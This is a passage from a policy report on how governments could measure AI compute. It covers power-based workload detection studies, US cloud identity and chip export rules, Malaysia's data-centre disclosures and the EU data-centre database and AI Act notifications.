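A cloud customer cannot normally alter its provider's records, but a company that owns its chips controls the software that reports these readings and could send false ones. To avoid relying on that software, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for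 models it had not been trained on. Disguised light fine-tuning, which changes only a small part of a model, was the hardest to detect, though an additional test caught most cases. Inspectors would need physical access to install the sensors, and Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip.

A single meter for a whole site would be far easier to install. Training alternates between heavy computation and communication about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. It found at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false alarm rate. Against the most effective disguise tested, it still found at least 87% of runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, that disguise increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by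 93% to 267%. But all the power data was simulated, and other equipment with a similar cycle also sets off the detector.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electrical current of an H200 chip doing the work its operator had declared, then flagged any current that looked different. The method detected at least 99.9% of the recorded windows of training, including disguised training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If inspectors monitored every chip separately in a cluster of 20,000, that rate would produce an unmanageable 2,300 or so false alarms an hour, although this extrapolates from a single alarm. The method also depends on complete recordings. When Kimpson left out the signal of an idle chip, the monitor was in alarm for nearly all of the time that the chip was legitimately idle.

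None of these studies measured a real cluster of thousands of chips. They support using classification to decide which large customers to question, especially alongside the customer's own declaration. Chip-hours can be counted without a classifier, so they should be the core of any total. The split between training and other work should be published as an estimate.

### The proposed identity rule of January 2024

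The United States came closest to adopting such checks with *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, a rule the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed on 29 January 2024. It combined requirements from two executive orders. President Trump's Executive Order 13984 of January 2021 told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities, because hackers rented American servers under false names and moved on quickly. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 added a requirement to report foreign customers who trained large AI models.

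The draft applied to American companies that sell or resell "infrastructure as a service", which means renting out processing, storage or networking on which customers can run their own software. These providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers, whatever they rented, and keep records on them. BIS could have exempted providers with adequate security programmes. Foreign resellers would have had to check their own foreign customers, and the American provider would have been responsible for making sure they did.

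Under the proposed rule, a provider would have had to report to the Commerce Department when it knew of a transaction that could allow a foreign customer to train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. Resellers would have sent their reports to the provider, which would have passed them on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* points out that the definition of such a model could have covered every sufficiently large model, whatever its purpose, and that the Commerce Secretary was to set the technical limits later.

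Biden's order required each report to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. With those two facts, officials could have counted large foreign training runs on American clouds, but not totaled the compute that foreign customers used. The rule did not cover domestic customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to American developers of the most advanced models, partly so that officials could verify what those developers reported about themselves.

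Companies had already raised many of their objections in 2021, when BIS asked for comments on the first order. They told BIS that providers had no standard set of customer data and normally required little more than an email address and a means of payment, so full checks would be costly. Some doubted that the checks would stop skilled hackers. Others raised concerns about the GDPR. BIS replied in the draft that the rule was consistent with national and international obligations, either because the information was not protected or because an exception applied. It also allowed providers to adapt their checks to their size and risks. In its comments, i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, still expressed "grave concerns" about the effects on users' privacy, on companies and on national security.

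Some companies also warned that foreign customers would leave. They were objecting to another part of the draft, the power to restrict or close foreign accounts, but the argument also applies to identity checks. Egan and Heim accepted that a scheme limited to the United States could drive customers to countries with fewer rules, and they proposed that the government agree on common standards with allies. Heim and colleagues likewise think that success depends on several countries adopting the scheme. Until that happens, the risk is greater for ordinary cloud services than for AI clusters, because a customer that needs 20,000 networked chips has far fewer places to go than one that rents a few servers. This difference will shrink as other countries build large clusters.

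A rule restricted to large AI customers would have avoided much of this dispute. Egan and Heim had suggested two levels, with light checks for all cloud customers and detailed ones above a compute threshold. Even light checks on small customers add little to the measurement of compute, since those customers account for a small share of the total.

The rule does not appear to have taken effect. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an entry in FR Tracker's automated index of federal documents, showed no matching final rule in February 2026, though the index could have missed one. The revocation of Biden's order also removed part of the draft rule's legal basis. A March 2026 presidential notice on GovInfo, the government's publications site, still lists Trump's 2021 order among the measures against foreign hackers. The government could still pursue identity checks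 under that order, but the instructions to collect reports on AI training and to make foreign resellers check their customers no longer apply.

### Joining the records of several providers

Even a perfect record from one provider can miss compute that the customer rents from other providers, buys through a reseller or owns itself. Heim and colleagues therefore want all providers to report in the same form, so that officials can combine the results. They want providers to record both the total compute a customer uses and the rate of use. A customer that divides its work between providers may stay below a threshold for total use at each one, but its rate of use could still be typical of a large training run.

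Providers could look for shared customers themselves, but competitors who exchange customer information may violate American antitrust law. Egan and Heim recommend official guidance on what the law permits, and note that the authorities have allowed companies to share information about cyber threats. They also suggest a cryptographic technique called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. If the providers all reported to one government office, they would not need to exchange lists.

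That office would still have to recognise the same customer in different records. Names are unreliable because companies change, translate and abbreviate them. The tax number that Egan and Heim propose would match one company across several providers in the same country, but it would not connect a parent company to its subsidiaries. If a group's three subsidiaries each rented 6,000 chips from a different provider, officials with only tax numbers would see three unrelated customers rather than one group with 18,000 chips.

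A common customer identifier would need to link each company to its ultimate owner and record when the link began and ended. If a group sells a subsidiary on 1 March, the subsidiary's chip-hours count toward the group's total for January and February and toward the buyer's total from then on. Officials would also need a rule for joint ventures, or the same chip-hours might be counted in full for both parents.

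Ownership links have to be kept accurate, and Egan and Heim hoped that an American rule due to start in January 2024 would help by requiring companies to disclose their beneficial owners. Such a register is useful only for the companies it covers, and only while they are required to file. Egan and Heim also expected some customers to keep hiding their owners, so they suggested that a government team investigate and carry out spot checks, which would be feasible because so few companies rent compute on this scale.

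Resellers would have to collect the same identifier from their customers and pass it to the provider, much as the January 2024 draft required them to pass on reports of training runs. Chips that a company owns have no rental record to match. Heim and colleagues would make large owners keep records of their internal use, and chip sellers already check many buyers for export purposes. If the sellers used the same identifier as the cloud providers, officials could compare what a company bought with what it rented.

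## Chip export reports and Malaysia's disclosure plan of November 2026

Since 19 November 2026, American export rules have required companies that sell AI chips to foreign data centres to find out who will rent the chips. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced this requirement. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, and companies can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS's press release (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

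Egan and Heim pointed out in 2023 that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips but could apparently rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top-ten importers of these chips, as new data centres there rented computing power to customers in China.

BIS now requires a licence for chips that will be used for large rentals of this kind. It also requires a licence for shipments to five countries, but exempts American companies on condition of monthly reports. Both requirements create records from which BIS could calculate partial totals of the world's AI chips, though neither is meant to produce a full total.

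### The licence threshold in H100s

A company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in any of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. One H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, so the threshold comes to

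12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

National Law Review makes the same calculation for newer Nvidia chips. It takes 334 B200s, 223 B300s, or five GB200 racks of 72 chips each to exceed the threshold.

The new threshold is 758 H100s, and servers with that many draw about one megawatt. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for about 7,800 H100s. The cluster trigger in the 2024 draft was 50,500 or 101,000 H100s, depending on the bit length, which is 67 or 133 times the new threshold.

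A customer with 758 H100s could not train a leading model. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit arithmetic, it would need more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that the 2024 draft treated as a large training run. But it could fine-tune existing models or run them for many users. BIS wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, so a low threshold makes sense.

The threshold depends on how much computing power the listed companies can use, not on the size of the data centre. A site with 100,000 H100s that rents 700 to a Chinese company is below it, while a site with 1,000 that rents 800 to one is above it. TPP also does not account for how long the chips are used. A customer that uses 3,000 H100s for one week each quarter exceeds 12 million TPP during those weeks, while one that uses 700 all year never does, although it gets three times as many chip-hours.

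It is less clear whether the threshold applies to the combined computing power of several Chinese customers. BIS refers in one passage to computing power for "companies" and in another to computing power for "an entity". If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s at one site, their total of 900 exceeds the threshold, but none exceeds it alone. Adding them together seems closer to the rule's purpose. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies the threshold and the method of adding as subjects for companies to comment on.

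BIS requires operators to count "linked data centers" together. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026) describes these as sites whose network lets them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". The 2024 draft set a minimum network speed of 300 gigabits per second, but the new definition depends on how the sites work together, so it can cover ordinary cloud regions that are far apart. An operator that serves Chinese customers from 500 H100s in Malaysia and another 500 in Thailand needs a licence if it runs them as one pool, but may not if it runs them separately. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the chips that serve such customers from the rest.

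A customer can also stay below the threshold by dividing its rentals among unrelated operators, because the rule has no total per customer.

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, National Law Review points out, because a chip installed there has not left the country. A Chinese company could rent 50,000 H100s in Texas without triggering the rule. The identity checks that BIS proposed in January 2024 would have covered that customer.

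### Customer checks and the records they create

An exporter that wants to show it did not know of a prohibited use must collect information on the data centre's customer checks. These checks must establish whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. This puts commercial pressure on data centres that BIS could not easily inspect, because an operator that does not answer may not get more chips.

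The checks have to cover more than the customer named on the contract. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the licence requirement also covers a customer outside the listed countries that trains or supplies models for a user inside one. If a Singapore company rents 2,000 H100s to train a model for a Chinese client, the requirement therefore applies as if the client had rented them. A data centre can find out who owns the Singapore company, but it has to rely largely on the company's word about its clients.

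Exporters must also tell recipients that any later restricted use of the chips will require permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Whoever has the chips at the time must get that permission.

Most of this information stays with the companies, because exporters have to produce it only on request. BIS receives other records automatically.

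| Record | Who provides it | When BIS gets it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly report | Probably the exporter | Every month | Shipments to American companies in five countries |
| Licence application for the five countries | Exporter | Before shipment | Planned shipments to other companies there |
| Licence application for remote access | Exporter or data centre | Before shipment or a change of use | Computing power for companies from the listed countries |
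| Recommender report | Exporter | When it uses the exclusion | Chips that only rank or suggest products and content |
| Customer checks | Data centre, through the exporter | On request | Customers and their owners |

Shops and social media companies file the recommender report to use an exclusion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the exclusion covers only systems designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest things to users, and that companies must submit the report online. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify. But a customer can run both kinds of system on the same chips, and shipping records don't show a switch from one to the other. BIS would have to rely on the data centre's operator to detect the switch, for example with the classifiers that Rahman and Tajdari tested.

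A data centre that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from the listed countries also needs a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue, or it may face export restrictions. BIS did not define "significant volume" for this purpose, though A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect the term to include anything above 12 million TPP. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) also finds that the rule leaves open which existing arrangements qualify. If operators apply as BIS intends, the applications will give BIS a count of large Chinese rentals abroad at one point in time.

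### Monthly reports from five countries

BIS now requires a licence for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it sees a high risk that they will be diverted to countries such as China. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if BIS receives monthly reports under a new section of the export regulations, § 743.10.

Law firms disagree about who files these reports. A&O Shearman names the exporter, and Morrison Foerster names the exporter, re-exporter or transferor, all of which send the chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names the American recipients. The sender probably files them, since it also files the recommender reports. Who files affects what the figures mean, because a sender knows what it shipped, while a recipient could also report which chips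 it had installed.

Including re-exporters fills a gap in the records. A server builder can put Nvidia's chips into machines in Taiwan and ship them to Malaysia without the goods entering the United States. That shipment does not appear in the electronic filings that exporters make when goods leave an American port, but the builder would have to include it in a monthly report.

An older BIS rule already requires exporters to file post-shipment reports when they send high-performance computers above a certain speed to a group of countries called Computer Tier 3. The new reports apply a similar method to AI chips, but only to shipments that need no licence because the recipient is American.

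To calculate a total for one country, BIS needs the model and number of chips, the recipient and its parent, the site, the date, and whether the chips are new to the country. It also has to add what exporters shipped to everyone else under licence, since a licence only sets a maximum quantity.

Even accurate reports would record only shipments. Suppose an American cloud company receives 10,000 H100s in Malaysia in January and moves 4,000 of them to Thailand in June. The reports could then show 14,000 chips, with 10,000 in Malaysia and 4,000 in Thailand, unless BIS subtracts the chips that left Malaysia. The reports would not show whether the chips were running, what work they did or who rented them. The exemption leaves other controls in place, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes, so the company would still need permission to rent more than 758 of its H100s to Chinese customers. But BIS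 would have to learn about those customers from other records.

BIS already uses shipment totals to set a legal limit in another rule. That rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, allows licences for some chips going to China only if total shipments of a product to China and Macau stay within 50% of shipments for use in the United States. If a company ships 400,000 chips of one model to American users, it can ship up to 200,000 to China and Macau. The limit depends on an accurate American figure. If a buyer in the United States sends 50,000 of the 400,000 abroad, the correct limit falls to 175,000, but the seller may never find out.

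### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The Biden administration had planned a much wider system. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips almost worldwide, with exceptions that depended on the country and the buyer. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives 15 May 2025 as the general compliance date. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, as Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports. The formal repeal came only in November 2026.

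One of the exceptions let a customer receive up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. That limit applied to the chips received each year, whereas the 12 million TPP limit in the new rule applies to the computing power available at a given time. Under the exception, a customer could have received 1,700 H100s every year and had 5,100 after three years. Enforcing the limit would also have required someone to add up each customer's purchases from different sellers.

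The rule would also have relied on the Data Center Validated End-User programme, under which BIS approved trusted foreign data centres in advance. Avellar and Grunewald write that approved data centres had to keep inventories and report twice a year. A&O Shearman, Steptoe and Holland & Knight all list the programme among the parts that BIS has now removed. BIS has therefore gained monthly figures on the chips that arrive in five countries but has lost a source of figures on the chips that foreign data centres hold. Few data centres were ever approved, but an inventory is a better basis for counting installed chips than arrival figures are.

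### Comparing export and import figures

On 12 November 2026, four days before BIS released its rule, Malaysia announced a plan to make data centres disclose their electricity use and their imports of GPUs (graphics processors, the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes). Malaysia has a strong reason to keep good records. According to Steptoe, when BIS reviews licences for the five countries, it considers how effective each country's export controls are and how well that country cooperates on enforcement. BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the American export system.

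Officials could compare exporters' reports to the United States with data centres' reports to Malaysia about the same chips. The figures would not match even if everyone were honest, so officials would first have to correct for chips that were in transit, in warehouses or no longer in the country. The invented figures below show the calculation for one quarter.

| January to March | Chips |
|---|---|
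| Exporters report shipping to Malaysia | 40,000 |
| Left in March and had not arrived by the end of the month | −4,000 |
| Left in December and arrived in January | +3,000 |
| Distributors and server builders still hold | −5,000 |
| Companies sent on to other countries | −2,000 |
| Expected imports by data centres | 32,000 |
| Imports that data centres disclose | 29,000 |
| Unexplained difference | 3,000 |

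If the missing chips are H100s, they represent about 47 million TPP, or nearly four times the threshold for a remote-access licence. That would justify questions but not prove smuggling. A university, which may not count as a data centre, may have bought some of the chips. An importer may have reported 375 servers as 375 units, although each contains eight chips. Five GB200 racks could likewise appear in an import record as five machines, even though they hold 360 chips and exceed the American threshold. Both governments would need to record the chip model and the number of chips in each machine.

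Malaysia's disclosures and American export records could also differ because of how the disclosure rule defines a GPU. Google and Amazon design non-GPU AI chips for their own data centres, so a narrow definition could miss these chips while American export records include them. A broad definition could include gaming graphics cards, which the American records may leave out.

The comparison works best when officials can break the total down by company. If the shortfall of 3,000 chips comes from a single importer, they can investigate that importer, but if it consists of small differences at 60 importers, careless reporting is more likely. Errors can also cancel out, so that the national totals agree even though one data centre forgot to disclose 2,000 chips and another reported 2,000 twice. Officials in the two countries would therefore have to exchange company records, which contain commercial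 secrets, or at least compare them under a common identifier.

Matching records would not prove that the chips were still in Malaysia. A company could receive 5,000 chips there, disclose them correctly and smuggle them out a month later. The exporter's report and the import disclosure would still agree, because both describe the delivery. Detecting the smuggling would require a later inspection. Inspectors would have to check that the machines work, in case they are dummies like those in the alleged Super Micro scheme.

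Electricity data can help with that check. If an operator claims to be running 20,000 H100s at full load in a data centre, the servers alone should draw more than 25 megawatts. If they draw only five, either the chips are not all running at full load or many of them are missing. But chips that are switched off or still in their boxes use no power, so low consumption does not prove that the owner has moved them.

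Estimating the number of chips from the electricity bill is much less reliable. Suppose a site uses 15 million kilowatt-hours in a 30-day month, an average of 20.8 megawatts. Cooling and other equipment might add 20% to 50% to the servers' power draw, and the servers might run at 60% to 90% of their maximum power. A server with eight H100s draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, so the site could contain between about 12,100 and 22,700 H100s. If half of its servers are ordinary ones for websites and storage, the range falls to between 6,050 and 11,350. Other chips have a different ratio of computing power to electricity, which widens the range again. Electricity data are best suited to checking a chip count that someone has already provided, so Malaysia was right to ask for import figures as well.

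### Megaspeed and the limits of purchase records

Purchase records can leave much unknown, as in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips from data centres in Southeast Asia. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia hardware and that American officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. Nvidia replied that it had visited several of Megaspeed's sites and found a small commercial cloud of the kind that American rules allow.

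The purchases showed that Megaspeed was a large buyer, but not exactly how many chips it had. At an assumed $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, including a share of the server cost, $2 billion buys between 40,000 and 67,000 chips. Even with an exact number, investigators would still have needed to know whether all of the chips were at the declared sites and who was using them. Smuggling chips into China would have violated the rules under any reading, but many companies believed at the time that renting chips in Malaysia to a Chinese customer was legal.

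A supplier's visit can help establish where the chips are if someone counts them and compares their serial numbers with the invoices. It reveals little about the customers, who log in from elsewhere. To learn about them, investigators need the contracts, the bills and details of who owns each customer, records that exporters must now ask data centres about.

The United States put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, which restricts sales to the company, on 24 November 2026, five days after the new rule took effect. The government can blacklist a company without a court finding that it broke the law, so the listing alone does not establish what happened to the chips. Monthly reports under § 743.10 concern American recipients, so they would not have covered Megaspeed, a Singapore company. BIS would have seen Megaspeed's future purchases in licence applications instead.

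### The dispute over remote access

According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, BIS issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, and confirmed this in 2014. The new rule partly keeps that position. BIS requires a licence to send the chip to a data centre that will rent out its computing power, but not for the rental itself.

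This approach is fairly convincing for new shipments. Export controls have long restricted what buyers may do with goods, and BIS can block chip exports to certain kinds of known users. An exporter can question the buyer before the sale, and the buyer knows the conditions.

The case is harder for a chip already in place. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) uses the example of a chip that stays in one rack while a customer from a listed country logs in. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the foreign country, so the operator needs a licence even if the chip has not changed hands. A court would have to decide whether this is a "transfer" of the chip or only the sale of a service. If it is a service, the 2009 opinion counts against BIS.

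The sharpest disagreement is over what the rules already required. In October 2023, BIS required a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China or another listed country. BIS now says this requirement always covered chips in other countries if such an entity was the buyer or the remote user of more than half of the data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight reports that BIS advises companies to disclose violations voluntarily.

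The old and new controls can give different results. If a Chinese company uses 600 of the 1,000 H100s in a data centre, those chips total less than 12 million TPP but make up more than half of the data centre's H100s, so only the old control applies. If it uses 2,000 of 10,000, only the new control applies.

The phrase "for an entity" can be read BIS's way, since someone can buy a chip in Malaysia for a Chinese company to use. But companies had good reason to read it more narrowly. BIS had not withdrawn its earlier opinions, and in its May 2025 policy statement it warned about giving access to chips when the provider knew, or had reason to know, that they would be used to train AI models for Chinese parties. That warning would have been oddly narrow if BIS had already considered most large rentals to Chinese companies illegal. National Law Review ridicules BIS's claim as retroactive, and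 Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable".

BIS's claim about past rentals may also make its new figures less complete. A data centre whose main customer is Chinese must apply for a licence by February 2027 to continue. Applying would disclose an arrangement that BIS now regards as a violation going back as far as 2023. Some operators will end the rental or stay silent instead, so the count of Chinese rentals would be too low. BIS would have collected better data if it had promised not to punish past rentals that companies report before the deadline.

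Congress could settle the question of authority by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit power to control remote access to restricted technology. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, leaving it to the Senate. The bill gives opponents of the BIS rule only weak evidence that existing law does not cover remote access, because legislators also write bills to confirm powers that an agency already claims.

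Members of both chambers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require exported AI chips to have location verification, and exporters to tell BIS if they learned that someone had diverted a chip. Location checks would be more useful for counting chips than the power to control remote access, because BIS could use them to update its shipment totals when chips moved to another country. BIS would still need the data centre's records to find out who was using the chips.

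## The European Union's data-centre database and AI model notifications

The European Union runs two compulsory reporting schemes relevant to compute, though neither counts AI chips. Data-centre operators send energy and water figures to a European database each year, and AI developers notify the European Commission when training a general-purpose model takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The database resembles the register of sites that Chaudhry and MIRI wanted from BIS in 2024, and its first two rounds show how many companies report when legally required to.

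### What data centres report

The database comes from the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) lists what operators must send. A data centre has to report if its servers, storage and network equipment have a combined nominal power of at least 500 kilowatts, excluding cooling. That is enough to power about 390 H100s in standard servers, roughly half of BIS's new threshold for remote access. Any site that could train a leading model is far above the 500-kilowatt threshold.

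Operators had to file their first reports, covering 2023, by 15 September 2024. Since then, reports covering the previous calendar year have been due by 15 May. Each data centre files separately, even if it shares a campus with others. A cluster that starts operating in January may not appear in the database until May of the following year, more than 16 months later.

*Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the European Data Centre Association (EUDCA), lists 31 data points. Seven describe the site, including its name, location and type. Eighteen cover energy and sustainability, two cover server and storage capacity, and four cover data traffic. None covers the number or type of AI chips or the identity of customers.

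The server capacity field comes closest to measuring compute, but its score comes from tasks that run on a server's central processor (CPU), according to Uptime Institute, which certifies and studies data centres. AI servers do most of their computing on other chips, so a rack of H100s could score no higher than ordinary servers with the same CPUs. Operators also have to report capacity only for servers installed since June 2024.

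If an operator can't determine the installed power of its equipment, it may report the maximum load the building can support. A building with 6 megawatts of servers and capacity for 30 could therefore add either figure to the total, though the operator must indicate which one it used.

The Commission can see every site's report, and national governments can see those from their own territory. The public gets only totals and averages for each country and for the Union, including the number of sites in each size class, their installed power, and their energy and water use. The largest class is "above 10 megawatts", so a site with 8,000 H100s falls in the same class as one with 100,000.

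### Who answered in the first round

The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), by the consultancy EY and two research institutes, analyses the first round of reporting. It counts 770 reporting sites out of an estimated 2,199, or 35%. Six countries supplied no usable data. One of them, Estonia, sent figures for three sites as ranges, which the consultants left out.

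| | Estimated sites | Reporting sites | Share | Installed IT power (MW) | Energy use (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% | 947 | 4,609 |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% | 1,311 | 2,417 |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% | 103 | 575 |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% | 92 | 350 |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% | 316 | 1,412 |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% | 114 | 636 |
| All EU countries | 2,199 | 770 | 35% | 3,739 | 14,088 |

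The 35% is a share of all the data centres counted, not of those that had to report, whose number is unknown. The consultants took the count mainly from Data Center Map, a commercial directory that operators join voluntarily, and corrected it with help from national associations. They could not find out how many sites were above the 500-kilowatt reporting threshold. Of the 770 sites that reported, only 608 were known to be above it. The response rate among sites obliged to report would be 28% if all 2,199 sites were above the threshold, and 41% if only 1,500 were. A sample table elsewhere in the study lists 529 German data centres instead of 456, which would lower Germany's share from 73% to 63%.

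No government could give the consultants a full count of the data centres in its country. Officials need a list of who must report before they can measure compliance or send reminders to operators that haven't reported. BIS would have had an easier task in 2024 because it would have had to find at most 15 companies.

Germany and the Netherlands submitted their data late, and Ireland struggled to set up a system for collecting it. According to the Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'*, Ireland's energy department replied that it welcomed the study and was working with the industry and the Commission on improvements. New reports for 2023 were still arriving in June 2025, nine months after the deadline.

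Operators also had trouble with the forms. At a workshop, 75% of 71 respondents rated the reporting process difficult or fairly difficult. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, had anticipated some of these problems. In January 2024 it asked the Commission to limit the first year of reporting to the indicators in the directive itself, because of legal uncertainty about the rest (DIGITALEUROPE, 2024).

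The most stubborn difficulty is colocation, where customers install their own servers in someone else's building. Colocation sites made up 54% of those that reported. Their operators supply space, power and cooling, but often have no right to data about the machines inside. The law still requires them to collect capacity and traffic figures from their tenants and add them up, which Uptime Institute (2025) calls "unworkable". Equinix, one of the largest colocation companies, ordered its tenants to supply the figures but gave them incorrect definitions. For example, it asked for server performance per watt when the law requires performance, and adding the two together would produce a meaningless total.

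### Missing and implausible values

The consultants first compared fields within each report, checking, for example, that a site's computers did not use more energy than the whole site. At least 95% of values passed each of these comparisons. They then checked whether four ratios fell within a realistic range, and only 76.8% of sites passed. The most common failure was in full-load hours, the number of hours a site would have to run at full power to use the energy it reported. Some sites had figures above 8,760, the number of hours in a year, and others had figures below 50. A low figure might be correct for a site that had only just opened, but other sites had probably entered the wrong unit or made a typing error.

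The database had no automatic checks to catch such errors when data was entered, though the Commission plans to add them. The consultants recommended excluding outliers, but their EU-level analysis used all the reported data. They looked for outside sources to fill the gaps but found little. The published totals cover only the sites that reported.

The study's figures for installed power can't all be right. It gives an average of 17,075 kilowatts per site, and about 723 sites reported a valid figure, so the total should be around 12,300 megawatts. That is more than three times the 3,739 megawatts in the table. The gap could have arisen if a few operators entered watts instead of kilowatts and someone corrected the total but not the average. The median of 1,287 kilowatts is a better guide to the typical site.

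Greece's published totals are 1.78 megawatts of installed power and 36.9 gigawatt-hours of energy. Dividing the energy by the power gives 20,700 hours in a year, which is impossible even after allowing for cooling. The likely explanation is that all six Greek sites reported their energy use but only four reported their installed power. Each total may be correct for the sites it covers, but the two cover different groups of sites. France's figures may have a similar flaw, since France reported more installed power than Germany but only about half as much energy. French operators may also have been more likely than German ones to report the power their buildings could support rather than the power installed.

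Operators at 35% of the Union's data centres reported a total of 3,739 megawatts. If the missing sites are as large on average as those that reported, the Union has about 10,700 megawatts. If they are half as large, the total is about 7,200 megawatts, and if they are twice as large, it is about 17,600. These figures reveal little about AI, because even the reported 3,739 megawatts could power anywhere from zero to 2.9 million H100s, depending on how much of the equipment is AI servers.

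Early results from the second round suggest that the sites that leave out data tend to be large. Uptime Institute (2025) examined the Dutch reports for 2024 and found that 27% of facilities had not given both their total energy use and the energy use of their IT equipment. These facilities had 48% of the reported floor space, so on average they were about two and a half times as large as the others. Treating them as a random 27% of facilities would badly underestimate the missing energy.

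Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) finds that confidentiality concerns compromised the second round of reporting across the EU. Response rates for compute reporting should therefore be weighted by provider size. If 95 small providers report and five large ones do not, the unweighted rate is 95%, but most of the chips may be missing from the data.

### The dispute over confidentiality

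The regulation requires the Commission and national governments to keep all information about individual sites confidential and classes it as commercially sensitive. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that Microsoft and DigitalEurope secured this clause. According to The Journal, an Irish news site, both had asked for an identical new article during the public consultation. *Copy, paste, govern*, by AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit that studies automated decisions, compares Microsoft's proposal with the final text and calls two of the regulation's passages on confidentiality "essentially plagiarized". The Commission denied word-for-word copying, according to AFP's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026).

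The industry has a real interest in secrecy, because a rival that knew a site's installed power and energy use could estimate how full the site was and offer its customers a better deal. The directive partly supports the industry's position, since it protects trade secrets and requires the public version of the database to contain only aggregated data.

Critics point to another part of the same directive, which requires owners and operators to publish information about their sites unless it is a trade secret. Legal experts told Schmidt and Joyner that the secrecy clause could violate the Union's rules on transparency. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to remove it, according to *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026).

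The critics have the better argument on the blanket classification. An exception for trade secrets implies that some of the information is not secret, and it is hard to see why a site's water use would always be a trade secret. The Commission has a stronger case for publishing only totals from the database itself, because the directive requires that.

Croatia, Hungary, Latvia and Malta each had only one reporting site, so each country's national totals reveal that site's figures. The regulation requires at least three sites before the Commission can publish a country's averages by type or size, but it sets no minimum number of sites for publishing total power, energy or water use.

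Most sites did not report in the first round, even though the confidentiality clause was already in force. Confidentiality also makes the figures harder to correct, because a local journalist or competitor who might spot an absurd entry never sees it. DIGITALEUROPE's *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026) opposes minimum efficiency standards on the grounds that several rounds of robust data do not yet exist. That is true, but the confidentiality the association sought is one reason outsiders can't help improve the data.

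### The AI Act's notification

The second scheme covers models. Under the AI Act, the Union's main AI law, the provider of a general-purpose model must notify the Commission if training it takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers set chips aside long before a large training run, so they usually know in advance that they will pass it.

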